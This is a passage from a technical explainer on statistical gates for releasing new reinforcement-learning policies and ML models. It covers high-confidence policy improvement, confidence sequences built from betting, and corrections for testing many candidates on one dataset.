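*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, a 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues, combines these parts into a complete gate. The user supplies a log of trajectories, an error rate α and a performance floor for the new policy. In the experiments, the floor was an estimate of the incumbent's performance. The algorithm uses one fifth of the data to search for a candidate and the rest to test that one candidate. It returns the candidate if the lower bound on its performance reaches the floor, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

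During the search, the algorithm predicts the lower bound that the certification set would give for each candidate policy. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the best estimated performance. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the best estimated performance. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that extends this work, explains that this policy doesn't necessarily have the highest lower bound. A policy that behaves very differently from the incumbent may have a high estimate, but its weights are so uneven that it can't be certified from the log. The search therefore has to account for the coming test.

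The algorithm tests only one candidate because each extra test adds another chance of error. If it tested two policies on the same data and returned whichever passed, its error rate could be as high as 2α.

With little data, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the search set and then fails the test. To limit this, Thomas and colleagues mix the new policy with the incumbent, following the new one with probability λ and the incumbent otherwise. They choose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the search set and checking on the rest. If the incumbent takes an action with probability 0.4 and λ is 0.5, the mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. Mixing also lowers the largest possible weight for that action from 2.5 to 1.75.

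### How much data did it need?

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to reverse up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. They ran the algorithm 100 times at each of four log sizes, with α at 0.05. Of their three bounds, only the concentration bound is valid at every sample size. With that bound, the algorithm never changed the policy at 50 trajectories but produced safe improvements at 900. The true minimum may be lower, because the next smaller size they tried was 200. Cross-validation reduced the requirement to 400, and with the BCa bootstrap as few as 50 were enough.

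The figure of 50 comes from a version that repeats the procedure as new data arrive, collecting each new batch with the best policy certified so far. Better policies produce more informative data. With 200 trajectories, the one-shot algorithm reached about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it used the t or BCa bound, while the repeated version reached 0.7 to 0.86.

But the repeated version also keeps old certification data for later tests. These data have already influenced which policy ran next, and so which candidate came after it, so the later tests are no longer fully independent. Thomas and colleagues expected the effect to be small, and in Mountain Car the share of policies wrongly declared safe stayed below 0.6% for every method, against the 5% allowed. They also saw no errors in ten runs of a simulated advertising task, but this is weak evidence, because a procedure that went wrong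 in 5% of runs would still have a 60% chance of making no errors in ten. Even with fresh certification data, the guarantee applies to each round separately. Thomas's dissertation bounds the probability of at least one false release in k rounds by kα, which reaches 100% after 20 rounds at α = 0.05.

The advertising studies give a better idea of how much data a business would need. For the paper on off-policy evaluation, Thomas and colleagues trained a simulator on records from a large company's website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The policy chose between two groups of ads up to 20 times per user. The incumbent earned about 0.0765 clicks per user and the candidate 0.086, or 12% more. With data from 2 million users, the 95% lower bound on the candidate's clicks per user was 0.077, just enough to certify it. Thomas and colleagues noted that such a small guaranteed gain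 might not justify the cost of deployment. Adding data from 3 million more users under the incumbent raised the bound to 0.0803.

In Thomas's dissertation, a repeat of the study with another company's data needed far fewer users. The incumbent's click rate was 0.432% and the candidate's was 0.496%. With 100,000 users, the lower bound on the candidate's rate was 0.447%, above the incumbent's rate. The repeat differed from the original in several ways. Each user had at most ten decisions instead of 20, the estimator had lower variance, and a tenth of the log came from a policy that chose at random. The shorter trajectories alone should help a great deal, since the weights multiply at each decision.

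In both studies, the simulator supplied the test data and the true click rates. Real users might change their habits between the logging period and the release, but the simulated users didn't. The results show that the bounds work when their assumptions hold, and that a busy website could collect enough data to use them.

### Comparing two separate bounds

The floor in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* is a single number, so the test ignores any error in the estimate of the deployed policy's performance. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) allows for this error. Its Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), designed for tasks like ranking search results, continuously learns a new policy from the deployed policy's log. SEA switches to the new policy when the lower bound on its performance is at least as high as the upper bound on the deployed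 policy's performance. Each bound can fail with probability α, so the stated chance of a false release at any one time is at most 2α, or 10% in the paper's experiments.

Requiring the candidate's lower bound to exceed the current policy's upper bound takes a lot of data. The table shows how many visits each rule would need to release the candidate in the ad example if clicks arrived at exactly their expected rates. Each bound has α = 0.05.

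| What the gate compares | Normal bound | Empirical Bernstein bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the gain, with zero | 4,400 | 20,300 |
| Candidate's lower bound, with incumbent's upper bound | 15,200 | 53,500 |

SEA uses the combination in the bottom right corner. The two estimates come from the same visits, so they share much of their noise. This shared noise cancels when the team bounds the gain directly, but it counts twice when the team bounds each policy separately.

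SEA's guarantee also has two gaps. First, the proof covers only one check at a time, but the algorithm compares the bounds after every round, and its experiments ran for up to a million rounds. Valid repeated checking needs a different kind of bound, which the next section describes. Second, the algorithm computes its bounds on the same log it used to learn the new policy, but the inequality behind them assumes a policy fixed in advance. High Confidence Policy Improvement avoids the second gap with its separate certification set.

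Jagerman and colleagues nevertheless saw no release of a worse policy in their experiments, which used simulated feedback on three text-classification datasets and three ranking datasets. SEA was most cautious when clicks were almost random, releasing nothing on any of the three ranking datasets. On one of them, an algorithm that learned from live users without a gate performed worse than the incumbent. On the other two, the ungated algorithm found improvements that SEA missed.

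A version of SEA without bounds switches as soon as the new policy's estimated score is higher. It never performed worse than the incumbent in the experiments, and it released the new policy sooner than SEA. In sorting newsgroup posts by topic, it had labelled about 1,940 more posts correctly than the incumbent after 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,080 more for SEA. After a million rounds, the leads over the incumbent were 564,000 and 540,000.

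This is a real argument against strict gates, but the setup favored it. The researchers had deliberately trained the incumbents on 1% of the available data or less, which left room for large improvements, and the point estimate of a large gain seldom has the wrong sign. Sunaryono's study of classifier updates also found that false improvements were rare among large estimated gains and common among small ones. The bound would matter more in a mature system, which has few large improvements left.

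### Doing without a certification set

Setting data aside for the test leaves less for finding a good policy. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin, 2023) uses all the data for both purposes. With probability at least 1 − α, its bound holds for every policy in a large class at once, whereas an ordinary bound holds only for one policy fixed in advance. The team can therefore choose the policy in the class with the best bound, and that bound still holds.

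The method treats a random policy as a mixture of fixed decision rules. It starts from a reference mixture that represents the incumbent, and the data then suggest a different mixture. The bound on the new policy's performance has roughly the form

estimated performance − a penalty that grows with KL(Q‖P) / n

where P is the reference mixture, Q is the new one and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A policy close to the incumbent pays a small penalty and one far from it pays a large one. If the bound exceeds the incumbent's performance, the team deploys the new policy. If it doesn't, the incumbent stays and collects more data.

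For years such bounds were too loose to use in a gate. Sakhi and colleagues tested an earlier one on four image and video datasets they had converted into decision problems, and it never certified an improvement. Of their two new bounds, one certified an improvement in every setting and the other did so in most, though it sometimes failed when the incumbent concentrated on a few actions. The policies with the best guarantees also had the best true performance.

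These problems left a lot of room for improvement. The more successful bound includes the term √((KL + ln(4√n/α)) / (2n)), which is 2.1 points at n = 10,000 and α = 0.05 even when KL is zero. In the ad example, the method would need about 78,000 visits for this term alone to fall below the 0.8-point gain. A single test on held-out data would therefore be better for small improvements. The reference mixture also must not depend on the logged data. Sakhi and colleagues met this condition in their experiments by training the incumbent on a separate 5% of each training set.

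### Keeping the incumbent's behavior where data are thin

Importance weighting works poorly over long series of decisions. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, cite a result that the data it requires grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Their alternative restricts what the new policy may change. (This "bootstrapping" has nothing to do with the resampling method of the same name.)

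The method counts how often each action appears in the log in each situation. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the incumbent's probability for that action. Suppose the incumbent takes three actions in some situation with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third appears fewer than N times. The new policy keeps the third at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to whichever of the other two looks better. Ordinary learning from a fixed log often fails on rare actions, because an action that happened to turn out well the one or two times it was tried can look like the best one available.

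Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where the incumbent scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times with different random logs and averaged the worst 1% of results. Ordinary learning improved on the incumbent on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies. With a suitable threshold, the new method stayed at or above the incumbent even in the worst 1%. High Confidence Policy Improvement was nearly safe but remained further from the best policy, even at its best-performing setting, which allowed an error rate of 90%.

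In a harder task, a neural network learned from 10,000 to 30,000 logged steps how to steer a simulated helicopter. Standard training produced a policy that was worse than the incumbent on average. With the restriction, the new policy was better on average, and with N at 8 or more it was also better in the worst 10% of runs. Because positions and speeds vary continuously, the researchers counted similar situations rather than identical ones.

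The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It states that, with probability 1 − α, the new policy is worse than the incumbent by no more than a tolerance ζ, which is

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) √((2/N) ln(2SA2^S / α))

minus the improvement that the log predicts. S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, V is the largest possible total reward and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. For the grid, S is 25, A is 4, V is 1 and γ is 0.95. With N at 20, one of the values in the experiments, and α at 0.05, the formula gives 128. No policy on this grid can score above 1, so a guarantee that it will lose no more than about 128 is empty. Bringing the tolerance down to 0.1 would take more than 30 million examples of each action in each situation.

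The method is therefore better suited to producing a candidate than to certifying one, and the team can test its output separately. Where the new policy copies the incumbent's probability for a rare action, the importance weight is exactly 1, so the rare actions that would otherwise have the largest weights no longer inflate the variance. The abstention method of Sawarni and colleagues takes a similar approach to single decisions.

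## Can the gate be checked continuously as data arrive?

In the ad example, the lower bound on the gain was about −0.38 percentage points after 2,000 visits, so the incumbent stayed. If the team recomputed this bound every day as more visits arrived and released the candidate as soon as the bound rose above zero, the guarantee would no longer hold. The bounds described so far each hold at one sample size chosen in advance, even those that are valid for any choice of size. Continuous checking needs a bound that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously.

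### How repeated looks inflate the error rate

Suppose the candidate's true gain is zero and the gate uses the normal bound with α = 0.05. A single check then produces a false release 5% of the time. If the team checks again once the log has doubled, and releases the candidate if it passes either check, the false release rate rises to about 8%. The rate doesn't double because the second check reuses the data from the first, so a candidate that wrongly passes one often wrongly passes the other.

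*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows how this continues. The table's middle column gives the chance that an ordinary two-sided 5% test finds a difference between two equally good treatments at one or more evenly spaced looks. The last column gives the stricter significance level needed at each look to keep the overall chance at 5%.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false finding | Level per look that restores 5% |
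|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | not given |
| 1,000 | 53% | not given |

With unlimited looks the chance reaches 100%. The estimate gets closer to the truth as data accumulate, but the gate compares it with the standard error, which also shrinks. Measured in standard errors, the estimate keeps fluctuating, and its largest swings grow slowly without limit (the law of the iterated logarithm), so it eventually exceeds 1.645 or any other fixed multiplier.

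*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) simulates almost exactly the naive gate. The two systems were equally good, and the program recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after each batch, stopping and declaring a winner as soon as the lower end exceeded zero. This happened in 16.4% of 10,000 runs, compared with 2.5% for a single planned look. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 37.6% for 100 looks with a two-sided 5% test, and notes that the rate grows with the number and spacing of the looks.

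Repeated checking also inflates false positives when the gate uses a Bayesian probability of improvement. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated a trial with 20 looks at the data that stopped when the probability that the treatment was better exceeded 97.5%. When the treatment had no effect, about 13.5% of trials still crossed that threshold, against an intended 2.5%. Reducing the error rate to 2.5% required a threshold of about 99.8%.

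If a team knows how many times it will look at the data, it can use a stricter significance level at each look, as in the table. Pocock's example is a lymphoma trial with five analyses. At the last one, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one drug combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The p-value was about 0.04, which would be significant in a single test but is above the 0.0158 threshold for five looks. The team has to set the number of looks beforehand, so the method suits a committee that meets twice a year better than a log that grows by the minute.

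### Confidence sequences and betting

A confidence sequence removes the need for a schedule. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size t, that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − α. For the lower limits alone, the requirement is

P(L_t ≤ D for every t) ≥ 1 − α

An ordinary bound meets this requirement only for each t separately. With a confidence sequence, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most an α probability of ever passing the gate. The team can therefore check the results after every visit, stop at the first success, or continue after an inconclusive result.

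The imaginary gambler from the discussion of lower bounds, here called the skeptic, can also produce confidence sequences. The skeptic starts with one dollar, bets that the true gain is higher than a hypothesized value v, and after t items has a wealth of

K_t(v) = ∏ᵢ (1 + λᵢ(dᵢ − v))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two systems' scores on item i, and λᵢ is the stake. The skeptic may use all earlier items to choose the stake but must fix it before seeing item i, and must keep it small enough that the wealth can't become negative.

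If v equals the true gain D, then dᵢ − v averages zero, so each factor averages 1 and the game is fair whatever the stakes. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, the probability that the wealth in such a game ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the skeptic stops on reaching 20 dollars. The final wealth averages no more than one dollar and is never negative, so the probability of reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20.

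The analyst discards every value v against which the wealth has ever reached 1/α. As before, the lower limit L_t is the smallest value left. A discarded value stays discarded even if the wealth later falls, so the lower limit never moves down.

In the earlier test with 2,000 items, the candidate alone was right on 120 and the incumbent alone on 80. Suppose the skeptic bets against a gain of zero with a constant stake of 0.2. Each item that only the candidate got right multiplies the wealth by 1.2, each item that only the incumbent got right multiplies it by 0.8, and the other 1,800 leave it unchanged. The final wealth is 1.2¹²⁰ × 0.8⁸⁰, or about 56 dollars, which is above 20, so the gate releases the candidate.

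The lower limit is about +0.26 percentage points, compared with +0.8 for the best bounds that allow only one look. A stake of 0.2 also happens to be ideal for these data. With a stake of 0.5, the skeptic would finish with about a tenth of a cent. Poor stakes never raise the rate of false releases above α, but they can delay the release of a good candidate indefinitely.

### What continuous checking costs and saves

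Sokolova and Sokolov measured the loss of power in a simulated trial with 20 planned looks. A method designed for that schedule detected a real effect 86.1% of the time, while the betting method detected it 72.3% of the time. When they monitored continuously, the betting method detected the effect more often. A method designed for a planned schedule is therefore the better choice for a team that will look only a few times, on known dates.

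Some of the loss occurs because the betting method doesn't use all of its allowed error rate. In the simulation with 100 looks, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* found false-positive rates of only 1.8% to 2.2% for three betting-type tests, below the allowed 5%. One reason is that the simulation checked the wealth only after every ten pairs of pupils, so the wealth could rise above 20 and fall back between looks.

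Continuous checking saves data when the gain is larger than expected, because the test can stop early. A team that plans a fixed test has to guess the gain to choose the sample size. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) simulated choosing the best of ten policies from logged data. The fixed test was large enough to identify the best policy 90% of the time if its lead was as large as planned. When the true lead was 25% larger than planned, continuous checking needed about 20% less data on average than the fixed test. When the lead was two to three times as large as planned, the saving was roughly 60% to 80%.

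### The gated deployment method

In *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas turn the betting game into a release gate for policies. The candidate π waits in a staging area, where it makes no decisions, while the incumbent π₀ serves users and records its actions, their probabilities and the resulting scores. After each visit, the gate updates a confidence sequence for the gain, V(π) − V(π₀), where V is a policy's true average score. There are three possible outcomes:

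- If the lower limit rises above zero, the candidate replaces the incumbent.
- If the upper limit falls below zero, the team discards the candidate.
- As long as the interval contains zero, the incumbent keeps running and collecting data.

For a gain of v, the skeptic's wealth after t visits is

K_t(v) = ∏ᵢ (1 + λ₁ᵢ(wᵢ − 1) + λ₂ᵢ(wᵢrᵢ − rᵢ − v))

Here rᵢ is the score of visit i and wᵢ is its importance weight. The main bet, with stake λ₂, is on the same quantity as in the ad example, (w − 1) × r, which averages to the true gain. The other bet, with stake λ₁, is on the weights, which average exactly 1. Both bets are fair at the true gain, so Ville's inequality applies.

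A bet on the weights can't earn money in the long run, but it can offset the effect of a log that by chance contains too many or too few heavily weighted visits. In simulations that estimated a single policy's score, leaving out this bet produced wider intervals, which contained the true value more often than required. To get an upper limit as well, the skeptic bets half the dollar that the gain is higher than v and the other half that it is lower.

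The new visits serve as the certification set, so the team can train on all of its old data. If training ends on Monday, the gate can count visits from Tuesday onward.

In the ad example, the best constant stake on the main bet is about 0.107. A click on B then multiplies the skeptic's wealth by 1.43, a click on A multiplies it by 0.95, and a visit without a click leaves it unchanged. If the skeptic used this stake from the start and bet only that the gain was above zero, reaching 20 dollars would take about 7,800 visits on average. A single planned test needs about 10,000 visits for 80% power. In practice the skeptic has to learn a good stake from the data, so reaching 20 dollars takes longer.

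A candidate whose true gain is exactly zero could stay in staging forever, because the interval should keep containing zero. For clinical trials, Sokolova and Sokolov describe giving up when the interval's upper limit falls below the smallest effect that would matter. A release team could set this threshold at the smallest gain that would justify switching.

### The digit experiment

The 2021 paper tested the gate on mnist8m, a large set of handwritten digit images. The researchers treated classification as a choice among ten actions, one for each digit, with a score of 1 for the right digit and 0 otherwise. The log recorded only the score of the chosen digit. The incumbent was a linear classifier, and the candidate used a richer set of features. The incumbent chose a digit uniformly at random a tenth of the time, to keep every weight at or below 100.

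The true gain was about 17 percentage points, and α was 0.01. The lower limit rose above zero after an average of 657 images over five runs. A live comparison that also used a confidence sequence reached the same decision after 440 images, 220 for each policy.

Part of that gain arises because the incumbent's score included the tenth of its choices made at random, while the candidate's accuracy of about 94% was measured without exploration. If the candidate explored at the same rate after release, its accuracy would be about 85.5% and the gain about 9 points. A team that wants to keep logging useful data should therefore evaluate the candidate with its exploration included.

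The experiment is also a fairly easy test, with one dataset and a gain much larger than most updates to a mature system would bring. It shows that the method can produce a decision quickly, but not how long it would take to certify a gain of half a point.

### Staging or a live test?

The main advantage of staging is that a bad candidate can't harm users while it is being evaluated. If the stronger digit classifier had been the incumbent and the weaker one the candidate, the live comparison would still have used the weaker one on 220 images. With staging, the only harm to users comes from the incumbent's own exploration.

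The weights mostly determine which method is faster. In the digit experiment, the weights could reach 100, and the extra variance explains why the staged gate needed more images. In the ad example, the normal bound typically needs about 4,400 logged visits to reach zero, compared with 7,400 for a live test split evenly between the policies. If the incumbent showed B on only 1% of visits, the bound would need about 41,000 logged visits and the live test about 4,900. These figures are for a single planned look, but large weights slow a confidence sequence in the same way.

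A model that predicts scores can reduce the variance. The gate uses the prediction as a baseline, so the weights multiply only the prediction errors. The correction averages zero even if the model is wrong, so a poor model can slow the decision but doesn't invalidate the interval. In the 2021 paper, using such a model to estimate the candidate's accuracy greatly improved the lower limit but made the upper limit somewhat worse. Splitting the skeptic's money between versions with and without the model combined the better lower limit of one with the better upper limit of the other.

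### Incumbents that learn and users who change

The 2021 method assumes that the incumbent stays fixed and that visits are independent draws from an unchanging population. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) relaxes both assumptions. The incumbent may update after every visit, as long as each version depends only on earlier data. Each visit's weight then uses the action probabilities of the version that handled it. Algorithms that always take the action with the highest optimistic estimate are still excluded, because they give every other action a probability of zero.

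They also remove the need to know the largest possible weight. In their illustration, a trial gives a new treatment to one in five patients, except in a small high-risk group, where only one in 1,000 receives it. Most treated patients therefore have a weight of 5, but those in the high-risk group have a weight of 1,000. The width of their interval depends on the variation in the data, whereas an interval based on the maximum weight would be far too wide.

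If the incumbent keeps learning, its average score in the log covers all its versions so far, so a candidate could beat that average and still be worse than today's version. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show how to use the same log to bound the difference between any two policies, so the team can save a copy of the current version and compare the candidate with that. Only visits from the date of the copy onward would then count.

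Changes in the users are harder to handle because the betting method tests whether one fixed value v fits all the data, and no such value exists if the gain changes. In a simulation where a policy's value shifted abruptly after 1,000 visits, the betting interval no longer contained the true average. Waudby-Smith and colleagues instead construct an interval that, at each time, covers the average value up to that time. Their method allows the population to change in any way that doesn't depend on the actions taken. If the incumbent's recommendations alter what users want later, the log no longer shows what would have happened if the candidate had been running from the start.

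Even a valid interval for the past average can lead to a bad release. Suppose the candidate would have been 2 points better over the first 8,000 visits and 2 points worse over the next 4,000. The average gain is about +0.67 points, and if the interval is narrow enough, the gate would release a candidate that is now worse than the incumbent. Molitor's method assumes constant values, and Molitor mentions novelty and fatigue as reasons they might change. A team that expects such changes could restart the sequence on recent data, but it would have less evidence for each decision and would need to account for the extra test.

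### Long series of decisions

Repeated checking has also caused errors in research on systems that make many decisions in a row. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that estimate how likely such a system is to reach a goal. These methods usually sample the system, compute confidence intervals, and collect more data if the result is too imprecise. Of the seven earlier methods the paper lists with this structure, six reused the full error allowance in each round, which invalidates their proofs. The seventh divided the allowance among the rounds, which is valid but wasteful.

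Confidence sequences fix the proofs and treat all the samples as one growing stream. Together with other improvements, they reduced the number of samples by a factor of 50 on average compared with the previous best methods. But this work assumes that the analyst can choose actions and restart the system at will, so it helps a team that can test its candidate in a simulator, but not one that has only the incumbent's log.

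In *ERCIM News* in 2026, Bongers, of the Dutch research institute CWI, described a confidence sequence for evaluating policies with many steps from logs. In a small grid game, an ordinary interval missed the true value at several sample sizes. Over many repetitions, the share of runs in which the confidence sequence ever missed it stayed within the stated error rate. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it is only approximate until the sample is large, and the full paper was still in progress. The amount of data needed can still grow exponentially with the number of steps, so a gate for policies with many steps may never reach a decision, even if it remains valid at every look.

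## What happens when one test set judges many candidates?

A confidence sequence lets a team check one candidate as often as it likes, but not try many candidates and release whichever passes, because each candidate adds another chance of a false release. This problem can arise when developers use the same data to pick the best of many candidates and to decide whether to release it. It can also arise when they pick each candidate on separate data but test one candidate after another on the same certification set, and learn a little about that set from every verdict.

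### The winner's estimate is too high

Suppose a team tests 100 candidates on a certification set of 2,000 items, and none of them has any true gain. If each candidate disagrees with the incumbent on a tenth of the items, as in the earlier example, its estimated gain has a standard error of about 0.71 percentage points. With independent errors, the highest of the 100 estimates averages about 1.8 points. With only five candidates, it would average 0.8 points. Each estimate is right on average, but the team looks only at the highest, which came out on top partly because its error was large and positive. Statisticians call this selection bias:

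E[max D̂ⱼ] ≥ max E[D̂ⱼ]

The left side is the average of the winning estimate, and the right side is the true gain of the best candidate.

Using a lower confidence bound doesn't solve the problem. If each worthless candidate has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is 23% with five candidates, 64% with 20 and 99.4% with 100.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this with candidates that were all slightly harmful, each with a true loss of 0.0205 against a tolerance of 0.02. The gate scored each candidate on 2,048 items. When it tested 100 candidates at α = 0.05 and released any that passed, it released at least one harmful candidate in 97.5% of trials. Testing each candidate at α/100 instead reduced this to 3.0%.

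The simulated candidates had independent errors. Real candidates are often checkpoints of one training run or variants of one model, so their errors overlap and the inflation is smaller. A team seldom knows how much smaller it is, but the standard corrections remain valid however strongly the candidates are related.

### Testing after a search

The simplest remedy is to choose one candidate on separate data and test only that one, as High Confidence Policy Improvement does. The team can then search through as many candidates as it likes. In an artificial example, Zhang and colleagues compared 441 blends of an old and a new model on development data and tested the chosen blend once on separate data. With 2,048 items per slice in each dataset, none of 4,000 trials released a harmful blend, and only 2.5% kept the old model.

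A team that wants to test several candidates can divide α among them, which is the Bonferroni correction. With 100 candidates and α = 0.05, an equal split gives each test a significance level of 0.0005, and the normal multiplier z doubles from 1.645 to 3.29. The spam-filter company needed about 13,000 messages for an 80% chance of certifying a gain of 0.6 points. If that filter were one of 100 candidates, the company would need about 36,000. The team can also give more of α to the candidates it expects to do well.

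The team can also test candidates in a fixed order, each at the full α, and stop at the first failure. Suppose it has ten blends of the old and new spam filters, containing 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the new one, and it tolerates a loss of one point. It starts with the 10% blend, which is the least likely to do harm. If the first three blends pass and the fourth fails, the team may release any of the first three but can't go on to the fifth, even if the fifth would have passed.

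This procedure needs no correction because it can release an unacceptable blend only if the first truly unacceptable blend in the order passes its test, and the probability of that is at most α. The team has to fix the order without looking at the certification data. A bad order doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it can end the testing before a good candidate is tested.

Zhang and colleagues took these rules from *Learn then Test*, in which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) developed them for tuning a trained model. A typical task is to choose the threshold above which an image classifier reports an object, while keeping the rate of false reports below a limit. For each possible threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the rate exceeds the limit, and certifies the threshold if it rejects that hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − α, all the certified thresholds meet the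 limit, so the team can choose any of them, even by using the same data to see which finds the most objects.

If the team doesn't know where in the order the good settings lie, it can start from several points and divide α among the starting points only. With 1,000 settings and 20 starting points, each test runs at α/20 instead of α/1,000. In experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, testing in a fixed order from either one or several starting points had much more power than the Bonferroni correction.

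These corrections protect the release decision, but the winner's estimated gain is still too high. Zhang and colleagues therefore use separate data to report performance. They also treat a repaired candidate as a new attempt. If developers fix a failed candidate and retest it on the same items, they have tested two candidates, and the second depends on the result of the first.

### BRIDGE: choosing and judging with the same labels

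A team with few labels may not want to lock some of them away. Sunaryono designed a gate, BRIDGE, that uses the same labelled rows both to choose an update and to judge it, but never in the same step. In the main experiments, 630 rows trained the basic models and 1,800 were left for the decision. The updates were simple ones, which changed the incumbent's decision threshold or averaged its predictions with those of other models. The gate works as follows:

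1. Split the 1,800 rows into three folds of 600.
2. Choose the best configuration on two folds and compare it with the incumbent on the third. Repeat until each fold has served once as the judge.
3. Pool the results and resample them 20,000 times to get the 5% quantile of the gain.
4. If the quantile exceeds half a point, choose a configuration again on all 1,800 rows and deploy it. Otherwise, keep the incumbent.

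Steps 1 and 2 are called cross-fitting. The 5% quantile isn't a confidence bound on the deployed model's gain, for two reasons. The three rounds may choose different configurations, and the deployed one may differ from all of them. The resampling also repeats the scoring but not the choice of configuration.

A simple rule that accepts every update with a positive validation gain released 1,064 updates in 1,100 decisions on 11 datasets that played no part in the gate's design. Of those releases, 203 (19.1%) were false improvements. BRIDGE released 284 updates on the same datasets, and three (1.1%) were false improvements. On 12 clinical tasks, the simple rule released 2,266 updates in 2,400 decisions, and 453 (20.0%) were false improvements. BRIDGE released 1,199 updates on those tasks, and none were false improvements.

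BRIDGE also rejected many good updates. Per 100 decisions on the 11 new datasets, the simple rule deployed 59.5 updates that truly gained more than half a point, while BRIDGE deployed 24.9. On the clinical tasks, the simple rule deployed 62.4 and BRIDGE 49.9. The updates that BRIDGE accepted on the new datasets gained an average of 3.9 points each, against 1.6 for the simple rule. But if a refusal counts as a gain of zero, the simple rule gained about 1.5 points per decision and BRIDGE about 1.0. By that measure, BRIDGE is worth using only if replacing a model is costly or a bad release does harm beyond the lost points.

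The gate was also less effective at separating good updates from bad ones within a dataset than the headline figures suggest. A random sample of 284 of the simple rule's releases would contain about 54 false improvements. A random sample that took as many releases from each dataset as BRIDGE accepted there would contain only about 5.5, compared with BRIDGE's three. Most of the reduction therefore came from accepting many updates on datasets where such updates usually help and few on the others. The clinical tasks show the same pattern.

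Sunaryono also switched the three parts of the gate on and off. The table gives the percentage of accepted updates that were false improvements. Its last column covers 11 more datasets from OpenML, a public repository.

| Parts in use | New datasets | Clinical tasks | OpenML datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (any positive gain) | 19.1 | 20.0 | 27.7 |
| Cross-fitting | 10.8 | 7.7 | 19.0 |
| Half-point margin | 10.2 | 2.7 | 16.7 |
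| 5% quantile | 7.0 | 2.7 | 13.7 |
| Cross-fitting and margin | 5.2 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Cross-fitting and quantile | 2.8 | 0.6 | 8.9 |
| Margin and quantile | 2.7 | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| All three | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The quantile had the largest effect on its own, although the margin matched it on the clinical tasks. Once both were in place, cross-fitting added little on the new datasets and nothing on the clinical tasks. Cross-fitting is designed to counter selection bias, which was small here. On the new datasets, choosing and judging candidates on the same rows overstated the gain by 0.34 points on average, less than the half-point margin.

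Cross-fitting made a bigger difference in a wider search. With 173 configurations, it lowered the false-improvement rate on the OpenML datasets from 3.4% to 1.2%. When Sunaryono increased the number of configurations to 11,249, it lowered the rate from 9.2% to 3.4%.

An ordinary certification set would also have kept false improvements rare. On the new datasets, the false-improvement rate was 1.3% when a third of the 1,800 rows were reserved for the test and 3.2% when half were. But per 100 decisions, these rules deployed only 13.4 and 16.2 updates that gained more than half a point, compared with 24.9 for BRIDGE. A t-test that repeatedly split the rows and chose the update afresh in each split deployed 29.8 such updates, and its false-improvement rate of 2.3% did not differ significantly from BRIDGE's. The advantage over reserving a test set seems to come from reusing the rows carefully,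 and BRIDGE is one of several ways to do that.

Sunaryono proved an upper bound on the share of accepted updates that are false improvements. An ordinary gate's α doesn't limit this share. On 1,400 synthetic tasks, the bound was 3.56% at 95% confidence. It requires tasks drawn independently from one population, and it describes the average over that population, not any single release. It has to be calculated afterwards from a large labelled dataset that the gate never used. The corresponding bounds for the real datasets apply only to those datasets.

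The clinical result needs the most caution. It comes from a second run that Sunaryono planned after an earlier one, with a different metric, had failed its preset criterion. All 453 false improvements under the simple rule came from two health surveys, and across the six data sources the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The metric, net benefit, gave one correctly flagged patient the same weight as four false alarms. The incumbent's standard threshold of 0.5 did not reflect that weighting, so part of the gain came from correcting the threshold. The accepted updates raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000.

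### When verdicts reach the developers

BRIDGE handles a single update. If the same labels are used to judge next month's update, the developers already know how the last one scored and can adjust their work accordingly. After enough rounds, a candidate may pass because the developers have learned which changes happen to score well on those particular items.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how large a test set must be to withstand this. Continuous integration is a software practice in which every change to the code triggers automatic tests. Their system, ease.ml/ci, does the same for models. A team writes a condition using the new model's accuracy n, the old model's accuracy o, and the share d of predictions that differ between them. For example:

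n − o > 0.02 ± 0.01 and d < 0.10 ± 0.01

The first part requires a gain of two points, measured to within one point. The condition is true if the measured gain is above three points, false if it is below one point, and unknown in between. In false-positive-free mode the system rejects unknown cases, as a lower-bound gate does, while in false-negative-free mode it accepts them, as the no-detected-harm rule does. Renggli and colleagues saw users choose the second mode to catch obviously broken models.

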